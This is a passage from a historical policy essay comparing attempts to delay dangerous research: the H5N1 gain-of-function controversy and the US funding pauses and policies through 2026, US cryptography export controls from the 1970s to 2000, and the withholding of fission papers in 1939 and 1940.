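Under a 1985 presidential directive, US federal agencies may classify the fundamental research they fund but may not otherwise restrict it, except where a statute allows. In *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, Imperiale and Relman (2017) consider classification impractical for findings from open, international laboratories. Most agencies that fund American biology also do not support classified work.

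Scientists can still choose to withhold information. A Californian team that reported a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise it. Later tests found that one of them could, which removed the main reason for secrecy. A temporary delay worked well here because one team held the information and was willing to wait, whereas in the flu case two teams had the results and both wanted to publish.

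### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had a stronger power, export control, and used it on Fouchier's paper. European Union rules require a licence to export certain "dual-use" goods and knowledge, which have both civilian and military uses. *Science* has its offices in Washington, so officials treated sending the manuscript there as such an export. Fouchier, who considered this censorship, applied under protest in April 2012, and the government granted the licence within days.

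Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether Fouchier had needed a licence. The rules exempt basic scientific research, but in September 2013 a district court in Haarlem held that the exemption did not cover this work, partly because it had a practical aim. In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside without deciding whether he had needed the licence. The judges reasoned that Erasmus no longer had a legal interest in the answer because Fouchier had received his licence.

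The licence rule therefore delayed the paper by a few weeks at most. The effect could have been much greater, because a refusal would have been a prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication in advance. American export rules are weaker. The lawyers Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin told the National Academies that researchers can usually free unclassified results from those controls by making them public, however dangerous the content. They added that export rules do not stop Americans from sharing information with one another inside the United States.

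An export licence is also an odd tool for this purpose, because it restrains a country's own scientists and denies their work to others at the same time. The Dutch government could forbid Fouchier to send out his paper so that hostile states or terrorists would not get the methods. It had no such power over Kawaoka, whose paper came out seven weeks before Fouchier's.

### The moratorium of 2012

On 20 January 2012, while the papers were still in dispute, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and for governments to consider the rules, and the moratorium ended up lasting a year.

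In January 2013, 40 scientists declared the moratorium over in countries that had settled the conditions for such research. They asked laboratories in the United States, and US-funded laboratories elsewhere, to wait for US rules. Those rules came in February and required the US health department to review proposals for certain H5N1 experiments before funding them.

The moratorium was narrow, like the one in 1974. The signatories could continue working on vaccines, surveillance and most other research on the virus, which limited the halt's effect on the field. Nobody measured that effect, but the simplest estimate is that the moratorium delayed one type of experiment by about a year in the signatories' laboratories, and by slightly more in those that depended on US funds.

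Several of those laboratories were soon active again. Fouchier's group published a further study of airborne H5N1 in *Cell* in April 2014. Kawaoka's Tokyo laboratory turned to H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had begun to infect people in China in early 2013. By that August, he, Fouchier and 20 colleagues were proposing gain-of-function experiments on H7N9 too.

In China, Hualan Chen's group at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute published a study in *Science* on 2 May 2013. The group had combined H5N1 with the flu virus that caused the 2009 pandemic, and some of the hybrids spread through the air between guinea pigs. Critics called the work irresponsible. Chen had signed the moratorium, and her paper came out only 14 weeks after it ended. A study that large must have begun well before then, but it is unclear from the publication date whether the group did the relevant experiments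 before the moratorium began in January 2012 or during it.

The Harbin paper is weak evidence that a rival gained from the pause. The Chinese group used a different approach from the Dutch and American groups, and no one has shown that it depended on their withheld details or moved ahead because they had stopped. The paper does show that by 2013 laboratories on three continents could do this kind of work, and the journals in Washington and London had little power over that.

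### How often laboratories infect their staff

The 2011 debate was mainly about the risk of terrorists and hostile states copying the experiments. In 2014 accidents became a more prominent concern. That summer the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government building near Washington.

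In October the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, published an estimate of the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They used US records of infections among people working with dangerous microbes in biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) laboratories. Between 2004 and 2010 there were four such infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year.

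A second set of records, from the government's infectious-disease institute, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work. At 2,000 hours per worker a year, that is roughly one infection a year for every 100 full-time workers. This rate is per worker and the earlier one is per laboratory, so comparing them requires knowing how many people work in each laboratory.

Lipsitch and Inglesby then used outbreak models to estimate how often one infected worker would start an epidemic that nobody could contain, and got figures from 5 to 60 per cent. Multiplying these by 0.2 per cent gives a 0.01 to 0.12 per cent chance that a laboratory making a highly transmissible flu virus would cause a pandemic in any one year. Using the range of death tolls that Evans and colleagues give, the average is between about 2,000 and well over a million deaths for each year that a laboratory works. Almost all of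 that average comes from a very unlikely event that would kill a huge number of people.

Fouchier rejected the calculation, arguing that average figures for BSL-3 laboratories did not apply to his, which had extra physical barriers, vaccinated its staff and had plans to isolate anyone exposed. He multiplied together the protection he expected from each measure and concluded that an infection would escape from his laboratory about once in 33 billion years. His critics found this absurd. Multiplying the figures is valid only if each safeguard fails independently, but a careless worker or a badly run laboratory can defeat several at once.

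He had a better point about the data. The infections in the US records came mostly from bacteria that rarely pass from one person to another, and none caused an outbreak. With only four cases, the true rate could easily be half or double the estimate. But viruses that spread between people do escape. In 2004 researchers caught SARS at a laboratory in Beijing, and it spread to people outside. The estimate is best treated as a rough order of magnitude, and even a rate ten times lower would leave a serious risk if many laboratories did the work for decades.

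In their note on laboratory accidents, Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly call BSL-3 the highest American containment level. The highest is BSL-4, where staff usually wear suits with their own air supply. The H5N1 teams worked at BSL-3 with additional precautions, so the US records come from laboratories somewhat less protected than theirs, and do not show what the accident rate would be at BSL-4.

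If the risk accumulates with each laboratory-year, working more slowly does not by itself make a field safer. At 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year, ten laboratories working for ten years have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one infection, and five laboratories that take twenty years over the same work have the same chance. A slowdown helps if it leads to fewer laboratory-years, if laboratories use the time to become safer, or if vaccines improve before an accident happens. It could do harm if a rule made each experiment take longer while the same number of people kept handling the virus.

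### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

On 17 October 2014, three days after Lipsitch and Inglesby's article appeared, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make the viruses that cause flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous, or better at spreading through the air among mammals. It also asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily.

According to press reports from when the pause ended, the NIH initially stopped 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them. Some exemptions went to scientists who needed to adapt the MERS virus to infect mice so they could test treatments. About 11 projects remained paused. They were a tiny part of American research on viruses, but some were in laboratories at the centre of the field.

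It was often hard to decide which projects belonged on the list. In 2016 an NIH committee let proposed coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology go ahead. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes the vetting as informal and says that the committee's members relied on assumptions. U.S. Right to Know is a campaigning group with a strong view of the matter. Even so, a pause that depends on predicting what an experiment will produce relies heavily on the judgment of the people who make the prediction.

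While the funding was on hold, the NSABB studied the risks and benefits. In 2016 it concluded that some experiments should not be done at all. It also acknowledged that the government had no authority to remove details from a paper it did not own or control, which shifted attention from finished papers to proposals. Imperiale and Relman also concluded that attention should shift to proposals, because it is hard to limit access to results once a study is complete.

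The pause ended in December 2017, after three years and two months. *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (The Verge Today, 2017) reported that grants for making such viruses more dangerous would now have to pass an extra review before the NIH made a final decision. The new committee approved flu projects from both Kawaoka and Fouchier, and *Science* reported early in 2019 that this work was about to resume. Together, the pause and the review had held up some US-funded experiments for more than four years at the two laboratories that had started the dispute.

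This is the clearest delay in the field's history, but it held up particular projects. Nobody appears to have measured how much the pause slowed gain-of-function research as a whole, or how much of that research laboratories in other countries did in the same years. Kawaoka and Fouchier also continued with other flu research and could look for money elsewhere.

The United States also applied its rules to research it funded abroad. Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam relied partly on NIH money, so a decision in Washington restrained its work more firmly than the Dutch licence had. The same decision did not directly restrict the laboratory in Harbin, which the Chinese government funded. A rich state can therefore slow research abroad, but mainly among friendly scientists who accept its grants.

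### The order of May 2025 and its aftermath

On 5 May 2025 President Trump imposed a wider halt than the 2014 pause, which had covered only three groups of viruses. His executive order required federal agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. In June the NIH said it would end support for such work by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and would suspend all other such projects until a new policy took effect. When the University of Maine passed the notice on to its researchers, it quoted a definition that covered work on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could cause disease by making the agent more harmful or more transmissible.

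Grantees had until 30 June, 13 days after receiving the notice, to identify affected work, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The NIH also refused to consider exceptions, whereas it had exempted nearly half of the projects stopped in 2014. *Nature* reported in July 2025 that the agency had suspended dozens of studies. It is unclear how many of these involved a virus that could cause a pandemic.

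The suspension was meant to be a bridge to the new policy, which the order had required within 120 days. The policy took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July 2026, and the NIH announced it eight days later. It sorts biological research into these groups:

| Kind of research | Federal funding |
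|---|---|
| Work that aims to make a microbe or toxin more dangerous in one of seven ways, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
| Work that could potentially have such a result | Allowed if an independent federal board finds that it is not in the prohibited group |
| Work in countries of concern, or abroad with institutions or individuals of concern | Prohibited |
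| Other risky work abroad | Allowed after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's oversight |

The seven ways include making a microbe spread more easily, changing which species it can infect, and helping it resist vaccines or drugs. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, so American agencies may no longer pay anyone to make the mirror bacteria that scientists warned about in 2024. Scientists who break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funds for up to five years.

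The prohibition does not yet cover privately funded research. The government acknowledges in the policy that stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation. Institutions that receive federal life-science funds must report relevant work paid for by others, but an institution with no such funds is only strongly encouraged to follow the rules. The policy also allows purely computational research, including designing new microbes on a computer, unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person.

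In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Projects that might still be allowed would stay paused until agencies had issued their guidance and set up the review board, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The guidance was due by 17 November, but a week later Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the projects as paused and listed no such guidance from the NIH.

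By then some scientists had waited 17 months. Part of the delay came from a decision about the research's danger, and part from agencies missing their deadlines. It is too early to measure how the delay affected the pace of the field. The policy encourages a worldwide end to the research, but it has no force over a foreign laboratory that does not need American money. By refusing to fund any work in the countries of concern, the United States also gives up the chance to attach safety conditions to grants there.

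### What the experiments were for

Supporters of the research argue that nature is likely to produce a pandemic virus eventually, and that knowing which changes let a virus spread would help people recognise such a virus early and prepare vaccines. Anthony Fauci, who then directed the NIH's infectious-disease institute, made this case in 2012. He accepted that scientists had a duty to answer public concerns, but warned that the discussion could delay or even stop important experiments.

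*The Fauci factor* (2026) is a hostile reply by Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now. He says that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the H5N1 experiments, and that officials commissioned a formal study only after the controversy began. He also argues that such work cannot predict the next pandemic. The next one after the experiments came from a coronavirus.

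His point about the missing assessment is hard to answer. His point about prediction is less decisive, because a study of H5N1 could be useful without predicting which virus will cause the next pandemic. Such a study's value depends on whether laboratory findings hold for the strains found in birds, and whether anyone samples enough birds to notice the warning signs. The research's defenders would have a much stronger case if they could point to a vaccine or an early warning that would not otherwise have existed, rather than appealing to preparedness in general.

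When the 2026 policy came out, the American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, said the policy's categories were broad enough to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but a scientist may not know at the start whether an experiment will lead to one.

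Critics and supporters disagree less about the extreme cases. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the prohibition and reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Imperiale and Relman recognise arguments for and against those experiments, but say nobody should try to make a form of HIV that spreads through the air. HIV shows no sign of evolving that way naturally, so the experiment would not prepare the world for a natural threat and could create a disaster that would not otherwise occur.

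## Cryptography: a government tries to slow research at home

The US government could delay flu experiments by refusing to fund them. It had much less success with cryptography, the science of codes, even though it tried for more than two decades to limit the field's spread. Cryptography is the main counterexample to the idea that a state can easily slow research at home.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way round this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the owner of the private key can unscramble it. This lets strangers communicate securely, which makes online shopping and banking possible.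 In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical version, called RSA after their initials.

The National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes why the agency worried about open research. Foreign governments might adopt codes the NSA could not break, or realise that their existing codes were weak. They might also learn how to attack American codes, some of which still ran on equipment from soon after the Second World War. But American businesses were starting to rely on computers and needed protection from fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also damage national security.

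### A letter, two patents and some grants

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference on cryptography. He warned that publishing such papers might break arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

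Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that he could legally publish. The lawyer added that the university would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him, according to an article in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). That October, two of Hellman's students stood on stage while he presented their papers, because a prosecution would have been harder on them than on a professor. The government did nothing. Meanwhile, the RSA team had offered its report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people had requested one.

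The government next used a tool with more legal force, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention. Each order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it indefinitely (Vanzant, *Dangerous Minds*, 2010). In the spring of 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received an order covering an encryption device he had invented. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described it to anyone except federal agents. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June and the engineers' in October.

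The NSA also tried to influence grants. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF) sent it research proposals on cryptography for comment, but refused to accept objections without reasons. The NSA had already missed its best opportunity when it approved an application from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the application's wording was so general that "the Agency did not spot the threat".

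In 1980 the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, objected to new proposals from Adleman and Rivest and suggested they ask the NSA for money instead. The NSF funded both anyway. Adleman got his grant that December. Rivest waited until September 1981, partly because MIT objected to a clause that could have held back his results for up to 60 days while officials decided whether to classify them. His wait of just over a year is one of the few documented delays to research, and there is no sign that it slowed the field.

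### Voluntary review

Inman also wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. By the NSA's account, his bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

He settled for asking researchers to cooperate voluntarily. In 1980 the American Council on Education, a university association, set up a study group that considered and rejected compulsory review of papers. The group instead proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could suggest cuts or delays, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, but nobody had to comply. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

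By 1982 the NSA had examined about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so this was a sizeable sample. Accounts differ on how long the review system lasted. Inman recalled that it ran for about a decade and then fell apart as people found more uses for cryptography. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, and reports that the NSA had asked for only a few changes and that academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm. The system changed so few papers that it cannot have slowed the field much.

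### Weaker keys for export

The NSA had more influence over products than over papers. The usual measure of an encryption product's strength is the length of its key in bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the 1970s IBM developed a cipher that became the government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and other businesses used widely. The NSA pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

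The NSA continued to deny having weakened the standard, including in written answers to a *Houston Chronicle* journalist, published in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992). The record is mixed, because some of the agency's other changes made DES more resistant to a form of attack that few outsiders knew about.

Export law gave the government a broader power. It treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer and could wait months for one. In 1992 the government agreed to approve certain products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) estimates that a personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. The other times in this table are based on that estimate and the same computer. Purpose-built machines would be much faster.

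| Key length | Status under US export rules | Time to break on a 1992 personal computer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Quick approval from 1992 | About a month |
| 56 bits | Freer export from September 1998 | About 5,500 years |
| 128 bits | Widely exportable from January 2000 | More than a trillion trillion years |

Even 40-bit encryption worried the NSA. Its interception equipment had to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second, which was difficult if many ordinary messages were encrypted.

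Software was also hard to keep inside the country. Philip Zimmermann wrote a free email program called Pretty Good Privacy that used much longer keys than the rules allowed. Federal prosecutors investigated him for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. During the investigation, MIT's publishing house printed the program's code as a book in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop publication.

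In April 1993 the White House proposed a different solution, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, but federal agencies would hold copies of the keys so that investigators could listen in with legal authority. The government hoped to prevent a mass market in phones it could not tap, such as one AT&T had announced the year before. Nearly everyone who sent written comments opposed the plan, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Hardly anyone besides AT&T used the chip.

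The government then allowed companies to export 56-bit products in 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys. It dropped that condition before the two years were up, but by then customers around the world wanted 128-bit products.

### Source code and freedom of speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online. He sued the government, arguing that requiring a licence for this was a prior restraint on publication. A federal district court agreed in 1996, and a panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999. The appeal court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed its rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide.

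Bernstein's victory therefore binds no other court. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. In 2000 another appeals court held that the US Constitution protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but that judges may also consider what the code does. Since then courts have often upheld limits on software because of what it does.

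The law is much clearer about research papers. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Since then, courts have usually required a government that wants to block publication in advance to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher expect any attempt to classify AI research to face the same test.

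In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although Morland had used public sources. This is the only time a court has approved such an order to protect nuclear secrets. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Diffie and Landau think it did so because it would almost certainly have lost on appeal. The government could hold back the article only until somebody else published the material, even though it had a specific law to rely on and the article was about the most destructive weapon in existence.

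### The rules of January 2000

Congress also pressed the administration to loosen the export rules. In 1999 a bill to do so passed all five of the House committees that had to consider it. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes itself. Under the rules issued on 14 January 2000, key length largely stopped determining whether a product could be exported. A company could export an ordinary retail product after a single review, meant to take no more than 30 days, and people who posted open-source code only had to notify the government.

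The government had given up control of the encryption that mattered least to its spies. Many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, and so did products designed to protect large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets.

### What Britain kept secret

GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, had discovered public-key cryptography first. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, an internal paper by its mathematician Malcolm Williamson, cites two earlier steps. James Ellis had shown in January 1970 that the idea was possible, and in November 1973 Clifford Cocks had found essentially the same method as RSA. Williamson then found a method very similar to Diffie and Hellman's. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) recounts that GCHQ disclosed none of this until December 1997.

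GCHQ kept the secret for more than 20 years, but its lead was only about six years on the basic idea and less than four on RSA. That is close to von Neumann's guess that military secrecy lasts perhaps half a decade. Even the NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had found the idea without access to classified material. GCHQ also made little use of its lead. In December 1977, after the American academics had published, Ellis still described the technique as under consideration for possible applications.

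### Why the controls on research failed

The NSA could not cut off funding for cryptography research, because it could not make the NSF refuse a grant and companies such as IBM paid for their own work. Cryptographers needed little more than a computer, whereas the flu researchers needed secure laboratories and, in many cases, grants from a single agency. Once somebody had published a method, anyone could easily copy it, and the government could not use a secrecy order to recall 7,000 reports that had already been mailed.

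Constitutional protection mattered even when no court ruled on it. Hellman thought that researchers who could not publish a paper would give a hundred talks about it, and newspapers, which had their own press freedom to protect, sided with the academics. Commercial demand then turned a dispute with a few dozen academics into one with the computer industry. By the late 1990s even the armed forces wanted to buy commercial software with strong encryption, but companies had little reason to build it if they could not export it.

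### The case that the controls worked

Diffie and Landau argue that the government lost control of research but kept control of what people could buy. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. Building one version with strong encryption for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else was expensive, and it showed foreign customers that they were getting the worse product. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere, so a rule that applied only to exports also limited encryption at home. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a similar case from June 2026, when a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models worldwide because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

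Diffie helped invent the technology, and he and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company, so they were not neutral. But in 1996 a National Research Council panel that included many former officials also concluded that the export rules were hampering the use of strong encryption inside the United States. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes the agency as delaying the use of cryptography until the mid-1990s, when it began helping to secure private communications.

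The NSA denied this in 1992. It told Abernathy that it knew of no case in which export law had prevented an American company from making or using encryption at home, and that it approved more than 90 per cent of the export applications referred to it. The approval rate is weak evidence, because it leaves out products that companies weakened in advance or never built. Inman's explanation is harder to dismiss. He recalled that good systems became available but hardly anyone outside governments wanted them. Diffie and Landau also acknowledge that encryption was hard to build into products and to sell.

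Nobody has measured the delay, but it may have been up to eight years for mass-market products, counting from 1992, when software companies were already negotiating with the NSA for easier exports, to the rules of January 2000. Counting from the RSA report would give twenty-three years, but for much of that time few customers were asking for encryption. The export controls probably had less effect abroad. The Cato Institute, a think tank that campaigned against them, argued that foreign encryption was as good as American and that strong products crossed borders anyway.

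American companies lost sales, and their customers had weaker protection. Inman later changed his mind. After thieves stole parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter jet, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he could make the decision again, he would want to know how quickly the academics could make their systems available to protect companies as well as the government.

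## Nuclear fission papers withheld during the Second World War

In 1939 and 1940 a handful of physicists wanted secrecy for nuclear fission, and the US government left them to arrange it, unlike the cryptographers of the 1970s, who resisted secrecy that their government wanted. The physicists hoped to slow Germany without slowing research at home, where they were asking for more money and quicker experiments.

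Fission is the splitting of an atom's nucleus. Chemists in Germany discovered it in December 1938 by bombarding uranium with neutrons, one of the two kinds of particle in a nucleus. Each split releases energy. If it also releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction follows. The reaction can run steadily in a reactor or release its energy almost instantly in a bomb.

### Szilard's campaign of 1939

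Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew which element could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share their dangerous results only with one another. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

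By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he tried to win over Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. Fermi thought there was about a 10 per cent chance of a chain reaction and called that remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it may kill you.

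On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was likely to try the same experiments. He warned that fission might lead to bombs and promised to cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie, describing his fission work but not mentioning secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and on 18 March *Nature* printed their finding that fission releases neutrons.

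Columbia's physicists had also detected the neutrons released by fission. They had sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then outvoted Fermi, who agreed to ask the journal to hold the papers. When the French result appeared, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

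At the end of March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, as did the editor of the *Physical Review* and a rival laboratory in Washington. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but went along with the plan.

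### Why the French refused

Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski rejected the plan within about a week. They told Weisskopf that it was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work on neutrons. Szilard answered that this work concerned a harmless kind of neutron, but the three still decided to publish.

Weart found several other reasons in their later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and all three thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented agreement which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting, or that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. If somebody else published first, they might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power.

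They wrongly believed that laboratories everywhere were looking for these neutrons. Columbia's was the only other group doing a similar experiment, so an agreement between the two laboratories might have held for some months.

Columbia then published as well. Szilard thought the decision was based partly on a misunderstanding. Rabi had learned that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that they were already spreading, but Szilard himself had told the physicist in confidence.

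On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022).

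### The review committee of 1940

When war began that September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the government's new Uranium Committee to organise secrecy, but at a committee meeting in April 1940 an admiral only suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard and Albert Einstein meanwhile used the threat of publication to press the government to take the research seriously. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to sustain a chain reaction in uranium and graphite, and asked the editor to delay it. Einstein then warned, in a letter forwarded to President Roosevelt, that the paper would appear unless somebody held it up. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States did any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring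 of 1940. American physicists were free to publish throughout those months, so openness had not made the work go quickly.

Szilard soon sought to withhold two more results. Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret. George Pegram, the head of Fermi's department, sided with Szilard. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. This was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to hold the paper back.

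Then on 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley. They had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step of the process Turner had predicted, but McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

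By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was arranging a review system through the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official account from August 1945, describes how it worked. Editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about publishing, he circulated them to a small group of specialists, and he then told the editors whether to print them. Participation was voluntary. To protect authors' claims to their discoveries, Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates.

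Within weeks the system covered all American fission research. Germany was defeating France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Breit's committee soon had few papers to read, because most physicists had moved to military work. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s was similar, but it lacked the support that the war gave Breit's system.

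### Did the missing graphite figure stop Germany?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were very pure graphite and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. Fermi's unpublished figure showed that graphite would work. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and a colleague in Germany reported that it would not, perhaps because their sample was impure. The German project therefore relied on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the plant, and the project never had enough heavy water.

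Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Mark and Scher quote a similar judgement by Arvin Quist, who wrote a history of secrecy for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. This is the strongest case that withholding a paper slowed a rival.

Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but, as Ord points out, nobody who needed the result seems to have noticed it. Withholding Fermi's paper may therefore have made no difference, because the Germans might have overlooked it too, though his name would have attracted more attention.

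Germany also had problems unrelated to graphite. Its physicists mostly arranged their uranium in layers, and did not try the more efficient lattice of separate lumps until February 1945. Bethe (2000) argues in *The German Uranium Project* that they were trying to generate power. His evidence is a set of recordings the British secretly made in 1945 of ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house. The recordings show that Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, did not know how to calculate a bomb's critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction.

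Popp, de Klerk and Reed used the costs and staffing of the American programme to estimate what Germany could have built. They conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, and might have built a few plutonium bombs only if it had begun a coordinated, aggressive project by about mid-1940. If Fermi's figure had been published that spring, it would have arrived just in time, but the German government would have had to commit to such a project almost at once. In June 1942 the government cut the work back to a modest scale, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

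The missing figure for graphite probably kept Germany from a cheaper reactor, but it is much less likely to have kept Germany from a bomb. Withholding Turner's paper gained very little, since a German physicist had the idea of using plutonium by July 1940, two months after Turner. The silence about graphite also misled the British, who had measured it wrongly too and regarded it as unpromising until the Americans corrected them.

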